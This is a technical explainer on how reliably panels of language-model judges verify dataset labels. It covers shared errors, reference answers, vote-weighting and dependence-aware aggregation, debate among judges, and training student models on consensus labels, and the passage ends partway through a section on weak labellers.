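
Judges who know the subject might accept 90% of true labels and 10% of false ones. Five of them would divide the ratio of wrong to right labels by about 59,000. Judges who don't know the subject and go only by how a label sounds will accept true and false labels equally often if both sound equally good, and the ratio then stays the same however many judges vote. If the false labels sound slightly better, each extra judge raises the share of wrong labels. For example, five judges who each accept 88% of false labels and 80% of true ones turn a set with 50% wrong labels into one with 62%.

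Now suppose that 20% of 1,000 labels are wrong, and that the judges know the subject of 800 but not of the other 200. On those 200, each judge accepts 90% of labels, right or wrong. If the developer keeps only the labels that all five judges accept, about 496 remain, of which 24 (4.8%) are wrong. The overall error rate has fallen from 20%, but all 24 errors are in the unfamiliar part, where 20% of the remaining labels are still wrong. With ten judges, the developer keeps only 293 labels, and 4.8% are still wrong.

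### No Free Labels

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge can grade questions that it can't answer. They used 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and wrote 160 finance questions, called BFF-Bench. Domain experts helped write the finance questions and their reference answers, which took about an hour per question.

One question is how a two-year telephone lease starting on 1 April 2023 affects a company's 2023 accounts. The company pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. Under the accounting standard, it can spread the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A judge that doesn't know the rule could easily accept $3,000, the amount the company paid in 2023.

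Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and one wrong step made the whole response incorrect. The team dropped the 13% of cases without a clear consensus. Five of the six models then served as judges, either grading one response at a time or picking the correct response from a pair. The table gives each judge's agreement with people on the pairs, measured by Cohen's kappa. It separates the questions the judge itself answered correctly from those it answered incorrectly.

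| Judge | No reference, judge right | No reference, judge wrong | Human reference, judge right | Human reference, judge wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with people much less on the questions it had got wrong, and Phi-4 did no better than chance. A correct reference restored most of the agreement on the same questions and responses (last column), which suggests that the drop didn't happen simply because these questions are harder to grade.

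An overall score hides the problem when a judge can answer most of the questions. GPT-4o answered about 70% of them correctly, so the other 30% had a limited effect on its average. Newer models would miss fewer of these questions but would have the same weakness on the ones they missed.

A judge doesn't benefit from writing out its own answer first if that answer is wrong. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on the questions it had answered correctly. On the questions it had answered incorrectly, kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, although the margins of error overlap.

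A good reference can matter more than a good judge. When grading single responses, the small model Qwen2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with a human reference, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with its own reference and 0.47 with none. When judging pairs, Qwen2.5 7B with a human reference and GPT-4o with its own had similar F1 scores, 0.85 and 0.86.

The study probably overstates the benefit of references somewhat, because the human graders had the same reference answers as the judges and were told to treat them as correct. Part of the agreement between people and judges therefore comes from using the same answer key. The team had verified each finance reference at least twice, which limits the problem.

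### Fifteen models on Colombian law

National law is a good place to look for gaps in models' knowledge, because their training data probably contains far less about Colombian statutes than about American ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without web access on 1,042 questions that legal experts had reviewed. Of these questions, 305 had four options and one correct answer.

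The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of these correctly, and the average model about 75%. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3%. Fifteen independent models with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98%, so the models' errors clearly overlap. The panel included some weak models, and a vote among the strongest four might have been more accurate, but those four also gave the most similar answers.

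Manrique and colleagues found that when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers don't give the rate expected by chance, which could be high. If the figure is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67%.

For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. The paper concludes that the models collectively know the answers but no vote can recover them. The figure is weak evidence for that, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions.

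All 15 models missed the same five questions, but not all of these are blind spots. One question depended on a document that the models didn't receive, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested doctrine. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", which models tend to avoid.

Missing facts are easier to see in the 737 questions that called for a written answer. Of the ten hardest, three asked which judge wrote a particular ruling and four asked for the exact article of a 2022 law on conciliation. Of the models' 5,140 numbered citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% named a real law that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% named a law that doesn't exist. GPT-5.4 classified the citations, and a legal team agreed with its warnings about bad citations in 91% of the answers the team checked. A judge model that doesn't know the statute can't tell a real but irrelevant article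 number from the right one.

The same answers show that a judge can learn little about correctness from whether a text sounds right. Two judge models scored each answer for relevance (how directly it addressed the question) and for correctness against an expert's answer. Over 11,055 answers, the rank correlation between relevance and correctness was only 0.08. Of the 15 models that gave answers, Qwen2.5 72B ranked first for relevance but twelfth for correctness.

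### How closely do judges agree with specialists?

In medicine, judge models agree with experts fairly well on average. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of verdicts across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. The median kappa in ten studies was 0.78. A useful comparison is how often specialists agree with each other, which Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues measured on five tasks in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026). Three commercial models used published rubrics to score the same responses that physicians scored. Two scores counted as agreeing if they were close, for example within one point on a five-point scale.

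| Task | Physicians with each other | Best judge with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses for published hospital cases | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Decisions on managing a patient | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Diagnostic reasoning, 19-point rubric | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency-room diagnoses | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

On three of the five tasks, at least one judge matched physicians, but it wasn't always the same judge. On diagnostic reasoning, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of responses, compared with 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude. Averaging the three judges' scores gave 44% agreement, so a developer who didn't know which judge to trust would have lost most of Gemini's advantage.

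Lack of medical knowledge isn't the only explanation for these gaps. Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on 93 physician-scored responses to two cases, and its agreement on diagnostic reasoning rose from 46% to 61%. That is too little material to teach much medicine, so the model more likely learned how these physicians apply the rubric.

Detailed criteria can help a judge match a specialist. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader with such criteria reached a kappa of 0.86 against the majority of three physicians. Individual physicians averaged 0.81 against a standard their colleagues had set. The grader's agreement was lowest, at 0.70, on whether an answer applied the evidence properly, and physicians also disagreed most on that.

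Legal experts often disagree about marks, so a judge model's mark can fall within their range without being right. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three judge models gave one Thai bar-exam essay 5.5, 5.5 and 6.0, while three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. The strictest examiner gave minimal credit because the essay omitted the decisive provision. Claude identified the same omission but still gave 5.5. The models' similar marks did not show that the experts disagreed about how much the omission mattered.

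A judge may also do worse on text written by models, which is most of what label pipelines contain. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human grader of solutions to German legal cases, using one expert's marks as the standard. The judge passed on solutions written by people but failed on those written by models. The result is tentative because the study had only five human reviewers.

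The evidence conflicts for languages with little training data. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge model marked passages in AI-made stories in African languages. Its repeated runs agreed well with each other, with F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.82. Its F1 score against human annotators was only 0.08 for Hausa and 0.07 for isiXhosa, or 0.20 and 0.17 with credit for partly overlapping passages. The annotators also agreed with each other less than the judge's runs did, so the task was probably hard to define.

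*M-GATE* (2026), however, found no such weakness. The average score of three judges correlated with that of three people at 0.78 for low-resource languages and 0.80 for high-resource ones. Giving a whole text a score out of five may be easier than finding the exact passages that are wrong. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with native speakers of ten African languages and found smaller gaps on coherence and naturalness than on linguistic accuracy. This fits the idea that judges assess fluency better than substance, although GPT-5.2 was too strict rather than too lenient.

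Asking a judge the same question in several languages doesn't supply missing knowledge either. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), a vote across languages lowered accuracy from 59% to 49% on one dataset and from 67% to 50% on another. It raised accuracy by about one percentage point on the other four.

### What reference answers repair

A judge that doesn't know the subject can still grade an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that a model that can't solve a hard competition problem may still be able to tell whether two answers are equivalent. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge that was given the official answers graded answers about statutes and agreed with people on 88.3% of them. It accepted about 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the correct ones, often because they were less specific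 than the official answer.

Extra judges may also be more useful once they have the relevant material. *GPBam* (2026) cites a study of German law exams in which the models received the full grading context. Pooling three models improved agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a kappa-like measure.

But a wrong reference can mislead a judge. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were wrong or inconsistent. One has a sign error and gives the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3. When the team deliberately gave judges wrong references, the judges rejected correct responses and could do worse than with no reference. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that a reference was wrong and didn't follow it, but the team saw no other judge do this. Model-written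 references that people had checked worked nearly as well as human-written ones, so a developer can save some effort by checking answers instead of writing them.

References can also be correct but incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied short answers to factual questions from the EVOUNA dataset, which labels answers by whether they match a list of accepted answers. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect in their sample were factually correct, while about 4% of those labelled correct were wrong. They then gave judges 26 correct answers that the dataset had marked incorrect. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

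References are less useful for checking labels, because a developer with a trusted reference for every item already has the labels. They are most useful for grading new answers to old questions. For new questions, the developer needs an outside source.

Feng and colleagues' own grader retrieves evidence from Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so the answer under review can't influence the evidence, and a model condenses the results into a short note. If the answer matches a reference, the grader accepts it unless it contains a serious factual error. If the answer doesn't match a reference, the grader follows the note. The table compares this grader with a yes-or-no judge that saw only the references. An error of 0 is perfect.

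| | Average score given to wrong answers | Average shortfall on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| References only | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| References and retrieved facts | 0.073 | 0.082 |

Retrieval more than halved the error on correct answers, but nearly tripled the error on wrong ones. That trade-off is good for grading a model fairly, but less good for keeping false labels out of a dataset. The grader also relies on the judge's own knowledge when the note doesn't have the answer and no reference matches, so gaps in that knowledge matter again wherever Wikipedia has no answer.

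### How to test whether a judge knows a subject

Asking a judge whether it can check something isn't a reliable way to find out. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models which rules for a credit-approval agent they could verify. The models agreed on the obvious cases but made the same mistakes on the difficult ones, and tended to overstate what they could verify. The study covered only 73 rules, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Letting judges decline can also lead to discarding mostly good answers. In Feng and colleagues' development data, 79–89% of the answers that judges said they couldn't judge were correct.

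A better test needs perhaps 100 questions from the dataset's subject, with answers from an authoritative source or a specialist. As in the test that separates familiar style from shared errors, the judge answers each question before it sees any label. Here it then checks both the true label and a plausible false one, in separate sessions. Wrong answers that other models have given make good false labels. The results might look like this:

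| | Questions | True labels accepted | False labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answered correctly | 70 | 66 | 7 |
| Judge answered wrongly | 30 | 25 | 24 |

This constructed judge gives the right verdict on 80% of all labels, but on the 30 questions it can't answer, it accepts true and false labels almost equally often. By the formula above, even five independent judges like this would reduce the ratio of wrong to right labels on such questions by only 18%. The developer can then repeat those 30 questions with a correct reference. If the judge now rejects the false labels, it lacked the knowledge, but if it still accepts them, it has some other problem, such as misreading the instructions.

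The test should ask for written answers if the labels are written answers. On Colombian law, the models' multiple-choice scores predicted their ranking on written answers well, but no model's written answers averaged more than 0.45 out of 1 for correctness. The test should also report results separately for each topic and criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends this for medicine, citing a study in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. In a panel, the questions that every judge answers wrongly matter most, because the developer can't count on any judge to object to a false label on those questions.

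## Can a different panel, voting rule or discussion fix the problem?

A voting rule gives the same verdict to every item with the same pattern of votes. In the worked example of five judges and 10,000 items, any rule that accepts unanimous answers accepts 5,680 correct labels and 392 wrong ones. A developer can look for better verdicts on items with split votes, or change the panel so that fewer of its errors are unanimous.

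### The case for panels

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller, cheaper models from different families. According to Kohli, such panels outperformed single large judges across six datasets. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) also describe them as matching or exceeding one large judge.

Kohli's panel of nine did worse than its best member on three of four tests, by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Kohli considers this consistent with Verga and colleagues' results, because they compared panels with the average judge, and averaging cancels the quirks of individual models. Kohli's main test fits this explanation, since the majority vote beat the average judge by 4.5 points but barely beat the best one. But a developer needs trusted labels to identify the best judge, and the best judge differed between tests. Without such labels, a panel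 is a reasonable protection against picking a poor judge.

### Models that solve the problem themselves

The strongest evidence for consensus comes from Liu, whose panel members each solve the problem once, without seeing the others' work, instead of grading answers. Qwen3-235B first wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and Liu compared several ways of choosing one. Self-consistency picks the most common answer among the 12. Cross-model consensus picks the candidate whose answer has the most support from DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, and breaks ties by how often each answer appears among the 12.

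On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, cross-model consensus chose a correct answer 56.7% of the time and self-consistency 36.7%. No method could have beaten 56.7%, because the other problems had no correct candidate. The difference amounts to only six of the competition's 30 problems, but consensus also beat self-consistency on the other six benchmarks, by 0.5 to 7.2 points. It did at least as well as four trained reward models on all four benchmarks where Liu compared them.

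Some of the gain on AIME 2024 comes from having stronger models on the panel. When Liu let the four models answer directly, their consensus was right on 70% of the problems. This fell to 50% without Claude or Kimi, but rose to 77% without Qwen or DeepSeek. To remove this advantage, Liu compared mixed panels with panels of equal average accuracy that sampled one of the four models repeatedly. Mixed panels were still 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and the science test GPQA, the difference almost disappeared (−0.8 to +3.6 points).

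Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, compared with 0.47 between models from different families. At those correlations, twelve samples from one model are worth about 1.4 independent votes and four models from different families are worth about 1.7, so the mixed panel provides slightly more information with a third as many answers.

Liu also had a single model score the candidates from 0 to 10, which worked worse than consensus on every benchmark. This doesn't prove that solving is better than grading, because the grader was one model marking its own work, while the panel had several models. A better reason to prefer solving is that judges who wrongly accept or reject the same answer all give the same verdict, whereas models that solve a problem incorrectly can reach different answers.

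### Why wrong answers scatter on some tests

Liu's results show how well a unanimous vote of four models works as a filter:

| Benchmark | Consensus right, all items | Items with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that are wrong | Unanimously wrong, share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
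| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 56.7% | 26.7% | 0% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 7.5% | 4.0% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 23.1% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 29.8% | 14.3% |

The last column shows the shared-error floor. The floor on GPQA is only 3%, but the models were unanimous on just 26 questions and wrong on six of those (23%). Liu describes the floor as near zero in mathematics, which fits MATH-500 and AIME but not OlympiadBench. The AIME floor is zero, but the two competitions have only 60 problems in total, so the true floor could still be about 5%.

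An AIME question has a thousand possible answers, so models that make mistakes at different points in a long calculation will usually end on different numbers. Multiple-choice questions have far fewer possible answers, so models' mistakes are more likely to match. MMLU-Pro has at most nine wrong options per question, and often only one or two are plausible.

On open questions, models give the same wrong answer when they follow the same convention. In one GPQA question, all four models gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the recorded answer gives the same quantity per gram. In another, all four linked an absorption line to the best-known spectral line of hydrogen, but the recorded answer is cold interstellar gas. Two of the six unanimous "errors" were correct answers in a format the grader didn't recognise.

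The floor also depends on how often all the models get the same question wrong. Liu's measurements imply that all four models get about half of the GPQA questions wrong, but give the same wrong answer on only about 6% of those. On MATH-500, all four are wrong on under 2% of the problems. The floor there is low mainly because the models do well on the test, and it could be higher on harder problems of the same type.

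The scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro are far below what models of this generation usually reach. The GPQA answers Liu quotes are numbers and phrases, although the paper describes matching option letters. Some recorded errors may therefore come from the prompts or the grading, and the 14.3% for MMLU-Pro is probably too high.

Developers can use the same method for labels that are programs by comparing the programs' outputs instead of their text. Liu ran four models' solutions to 164 programming tasks on the same inputs. When all four solutions to a task produced identical outputs, 95.2% of the programs passed separate tests, compared with 52.9% when the outputs differed.

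### Weighting the judges

Majority voting counts a good judge and a poor one equally. If judges err independently and judge j is right with probability p_j on a yes-or-no question, the best rule gives its vote the weight

$$w_j = \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

and picks the answer with the larger total. Take one judge who is right 90% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the good judge always overrules the other two. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time and the plain majority only 79%.

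The weights require known accuracies. Dawid–Skene estimation, a method from 1979, works them out from the votes alone:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional label.
2. Compare each judge's votes with the provisional labels to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of error.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each label, assuming that the judges err independently.
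4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels settle.

This works if most judges are competent and their errors are unrelated. If several judges share their errors, it can rate the wrong judges as the most accurate. Suppose three judges always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time, while two others are independent and right 90% of the time. The three always form a majority, so step 2 estimates their accuracy at 100%. The two better judges agree with them on 66% of items, so their estimated accuracy is only 66%. The final labels are right 70% of the time, even though the two better judges agree with each other on 82% of items and are right on 99% of those.

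*Who can we trust?*, by Qian, Sun and colleagues, presents a method for estimating, without labels, the reliability of judges that compare pairs of texts. The method infers the ranking of the texts and the reliability of each judge together, and it gives better rankings than averaging. The reliability estimates correlate strongly with consistency, meaning how rarely a judge makes contradictory choices such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But a judge that makes the same error every time can also be perfectly consistent.

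### Modelling the dependence between judges

Suppose three judges, A, B and C, are each right 80% of the time, and B and C always vote the same way. If B and C vote yes and A votes no, a rule that assumes the judges are independent gives yes an 80% chance of being correct. The true chance is 50%, because B and C together provide only as much evidence as one vote.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, correct for this with a model from the physics of magnets. Each vote J_j is 0 or 1, and the probability of a pattern of votes, given the true label y, is

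$$P(J \mid y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\Big)$$

The number h_j describes how readily judge j votes 1 on items with label y. W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to vote 1 together and negative if they tend not to. If all the W are zero, the judges are independent. If the W are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for the dependence between judges. If the W differ between labels, the best rule also depends on which pairs of judges voted 1 together. As with Dawid–Skene, an algorithm estimates everything from the votes, without true labels.

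A toy example has three judges and two equally common labels. Judges 1 and 3 tend to vote alike, and judge 2 tends to differ from both. On one item, judge 1 votes 0, and judges 2 and 3 vote 1.

| | True label 0 | True label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 votes 1 | 91.5% | 28.0% |
| Judge 2 votes 1 | 2.8% | 38.3% |
| Judge 3 votes 1 | 98.0% | 25.5% |
| Votes 0, 1, 1 if the judges were independent | 0.23% | 7.02% |
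| Votes 0, 1, 1 in fact | 0.48% | 0.02% |

The majority verdict is 1. A rule that uses each judge's error rates but assumes their errors are independent gives label 1 a probability of 97%. The correct probability is 4%, because judges 2 and 3 almost never both vote 1 when the true label is 1. Ignoring dependence can therefore reverse the answer, but this panel is unusual. Judges 1 and 3 are wrong most of the time, and this pattern of votes occurs on only one item in 400.

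Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested the model on the votes of ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.2:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, independence assumed | Ising model, W differs by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Is a summary correct? | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.1% |

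### Kohli's test of voting rules

Kohli found almost no benefit from changing the voting rule. The last row below is the accuracy Kohli predicts for nine judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors.

| | Sentence pairs, first set | Sentence pairs, second set | More plausible explanation | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
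| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted to reduce correlated error | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Independent judges (predicted) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Dawid–Skene and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and independent judges. The rule that accounts for correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on the explanations, so Kohli calls it unstable. Both weighted rules had an advantage because their weights were set using true labels. Liu also found that weighting by accuracy changed results by at most about one point.

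These results don't contradict the gains from the Ising model, because Kohli didn't test that model and used other judges and tasks. But Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting scheme could extract a third independent vote from this panel. The effective number of votes doesn't limit how much information a rule can extract from the pattern of votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this with an extreme case in which every judge votes 1 half the time, whatever the true label, but the judges tend to vote together only when the true label is one of the two. A rule that assumes independence can't use these votes to tell the labels apart, while a rule that uses how strongly the judges agree makes almost no errors once the panel is large.

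The Ising model's gains are also less impressive than they look. About half of the summaries were correct, so a majority vote that is right 56% of the time is only slightly better than chance. The vote could score this low if most judges accept nearly every summary, and a developer could partly fix this by requiring more than a simple majority. The main results also leave out the best single judge, which was the hardest baseline to beat in Kohli's tests. Running the Ising model on Kohli's votes would largely settle how much it improves on simpler methods.

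With ten judges, the version in the table has 111 numbers to estimate, and the weighted vote has 21. The researchers used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task. On Kohli's first set, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, so even a perfect rule for choosing among their answers would reach only 94.9% accuracy.

A rule for combining models' answers can also learn from more than their votes. Kallem (2026, *Learning to Trust the Crowd*) trained one on about 3,200 questions with known answers, using features such as how similar the answers are and how coherent the reasoning looks. With three small models, the rule answered 60.3% of test questions correctly, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote. The paper may not be fully reliable, because one of its case studies has most of the models repeating a myth about vaccines while two others avoid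 it, which is impossible with three models. The rule also has to choose one of the three models' answers, so it can't correct an error that all of them make.

### Robust averaging

When judges give scores, one faulty score can distort the average. Acharya and colleagues found that the software that reads judges' replies recorded a zero when it failed to read a reply. This happened with 0.6% of replies in one benchmark, 3.4% in another, and up to 33% for the smallest judge. If two judges give 4 out of 5 and the third's score is recorded as 0, the average drops to 2.7.

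The RoPoLL method replaces the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. For a single score, this is the ordinary median, here 4. When judges give several scores, such as accuracy and clarity, the algorithm starts from the average. It then weights each judge by one divided by their distance from that point, recalculates the average with those weights and repeats, so a judge far from the others soon has little influence.

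Acharya and colleagues replaced 30% of the scores in one test with random extremes. A panel of three small judges then had a typical error of 1.18 points using the geometric median and about 1.45 using averaging. With no added corruption, the geometric median was at most 6% worse than averaging.

RoPoLL protects against a minority of faulty judges, but not against an error that most judges share. Suppose the true score is 5 and five judges give 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5. The average is 3.2, but the robust method's median is 2, which is further from the true score because the method treats the two correct scores as the faulty ones.

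### Discussion among judges

Judges can also see one another's answers and argue before they vote, as in the debate stage of the telecom pipeline. According to Liu, it is contested whether combining models, by debate or other means, improves on a single well-prompted model. Acharya and colleagues point out that debate gives judges a chance to correct errors but, by design, makes their answers depend on one another.

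In the worked example, the majority outvotes one or two correct judges on 1,276 items. Discussion could fix these labels if the correct judges persuade the rest. It could also introduce errors on the 2,652 items where three or four judges are right, if the wrong minority is more persuasive. On the 392 unanimous errors, no judge has the right answer to argue for.

If the judges conform to the majority during discussion, accuracy stays at 83.3%, but every verdict becomes unanimous. A developer who keeps only unanimous labels would then accept 1,668 wrong labels instead of 392. It is safer to record each judge's answer before discussion and filter on those answers.

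*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (Gupta, 2026) studies how checks against a true source can correct a group's wrong consensus. The group shares a record with 16 slots, each holding one of two values, and 14 slots start out wrong. In an ordinary update, a model reads three randomly chosen slots and writes the value it finds most plausible into another random slot. A check writes the true value into a random slot.

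If the model always follows the majority of the three reports and a share x of the slots is wrong, the next value it writes is wrong with probability

$$g(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$$

At the start, x is 0.875 and g is 0.96, so ordinary updates quickly undo a correction. When x is below one half, g is smaller than x, and the group tends to correct itself. Nine checks in a row bring the expected share below one half, but the group then recovers only 52% of the time, because chance still matters in such a small group. Raising the chance of recovery to 95% takes 23 checks, partly because random checks often hit the same slot twice.

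In this calculation, with 12 checks among 128 updates, an average of 30% of slots end up wrong if all the checks come first, 46% if they all come last and 69% if they are spread out. Early checks can push the group past the tipping point, but the majority overwrites the results of isolated checks.

The results from real language models are less clear. GPT-4.1 mini followed the majority almost perfectly and ended with 34% of slots wrong with early checks, 60% with spread checks and 46% with late checks. GPT-4.1 nano followed the majority less closely and did best with late checks. Each combination had only 18 runs, and none of the four planned comparisons reached statistical significance.

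The true value was random, so the models also had no knowledge of their own. Following the majority was therefore sensible, and the experiment doesn't measure how often a judge would abandon a correct belief. Gupta also notes that a system that can look up the true value once and write it into every slot doesn't need this kind of scheduling. Likewise, a developer who has the true answer to one item can just correct its label. Early checks seem more useful for beliefs that judges apply to many items, such as the false belief that income grades stop at D. The developer can look up the valid codes and put them in every judge's prompt before judging begins.

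### When another judge helps

An extra judge improves a panel only if it is right where the others are wrong. If an even-sized panel breaks ties by tossing a coin, one more judge raises the accuracy of the majority only if it is right on more than half of the tied items. If the developer keeps only unanimous labels, the new judge has to reject a larger share of the panel's unanimous errors than of its correct labels. The table adds different sixth judges to the panel in the worked example:

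| Sixth judge | Its overall accuracy | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5,680 | 392 | 6.5% |
| Errs only on items where others also err | 90% | 5,680 | 392 | 6.5% |
| Same kind as the other five | 80% | 5,418 | 320 | 5.6% |
| Independent of the other five | 70% | 3,976 | 118 | 2.9% |

The least accurate judge removes the most errors, because its mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. It also discards 1,704 correct labels, which may be acceptable when new items are easy to generate. The most accurate judge removes no errors, because it repeats every error the panel made unanimously.

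Kohli's panel provides weak evidence of the same effect. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely match those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6). Llama 4 Scout was slightly less accurate than Gemini, but its errors were less like the others', and removing it lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Differences this small could be due to chance, especially with nine judges to compare. Still, removing any one of six judges raised accuracy, so most of the panel cost money to run without improving the result.

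A developer can choose a new judge by testing candidates on items that the current panel unanimously got wrong. In the worked example, a random sample of 300 items with trusted labels would contain only about 12 of these, so it makes sense to save every one that turns up. A candidate that accepts most of the saved errors will add little to the panel, however well it scores overall.

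## What happens to a model trained on labels that models agreed on?

In the worked example of five judges and 10,000 items, a developer who keeps only unanimous labels has 6,072, of which 392 are wrong. The harm those 392 do to a new model (the student) depends partly on the training method. In supervised learning, the labels stay fixed, and training adjusts the student's weights to make each recorded label more probable. In reinforcement learning, the student generates its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers score each answer by whether it matches the student's own majority answer, so the labels change as the student changes.

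### Learning from fixed labels

A consensus filter mainly removes errors that the judges don't share, which are probably the more scattered ones. The errors that remain are mostly consistent ones, which a student can't average out. (If the labels are written answers, the student also picks up the labeller's style, which a related judge may later favour.)

Consensus labels can still train a good classifier. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) had three small open models decide whether news sentences contained biased wording, and used the majority verdict as the label. They trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, on about 34,000 of the resulting 48,330 labelled sentences, and another copy of RoBERTa on about 3,000 sentences labelled by experts. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient on two expert-labelled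 test sets, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| | BABE | BASIL |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.569 | – |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 0.588 | – |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.614 | – |
| Majority vote of the three | 0.639 | – |
| RoBERTa, 34,000 model-made labels | 0.662 | 0.205 |
| RoBERTa, 3,000 model-made labels | 0.638 | 0.201 |
| RoBERTa, 3,000 expert labels | 0.678 | 0.174 |

The student trained on all the model-made labels beat each of the models that had labelled its data. Its lead over their majority vote was small and could be luck, since the BABE test has only 1,000 sentences and the team trained each classifier once. On BABE, the student nearly matched the expert-trained classifier, even though that classifier had trained on sentences from the same source as the test. The student did better than the expert-trained classifier on BASIL, though both did poorly there.

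The two classifiers make different mistakes. When the team inserted loaded words into neutral sentences, the model-trained classifier flagged 66% of the altered sentences and the expert-trained one flagged 41%. But when the team swapped the minority group named in a sentence for another, which should not affect the label, the model-trained classifier changed its label 14.8% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the expert-trained one.

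The model-made labels also depended on human labels. Horych and colleagues used expert labels from BABE to rank 13 candidate models before choosing the three, and each prompt contained up to eight expert-labelled examples. The three models could therefore learn the BABE experts' conventions, and matching those conventions improved scores on the BABE test.

### A student that knows more than its labeller

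A student can also outperform its labeller because it can already answer some questions that the labeller gets wrong. Goel and colleagues studied this on 15 language tasks, using four weak labellers with 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students with 7 to 9 billion. They first trained each labeller on the task's true labels, so it initially performed better than the student, which had not yet been trained on the task.

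| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak labeller | 79.2% |
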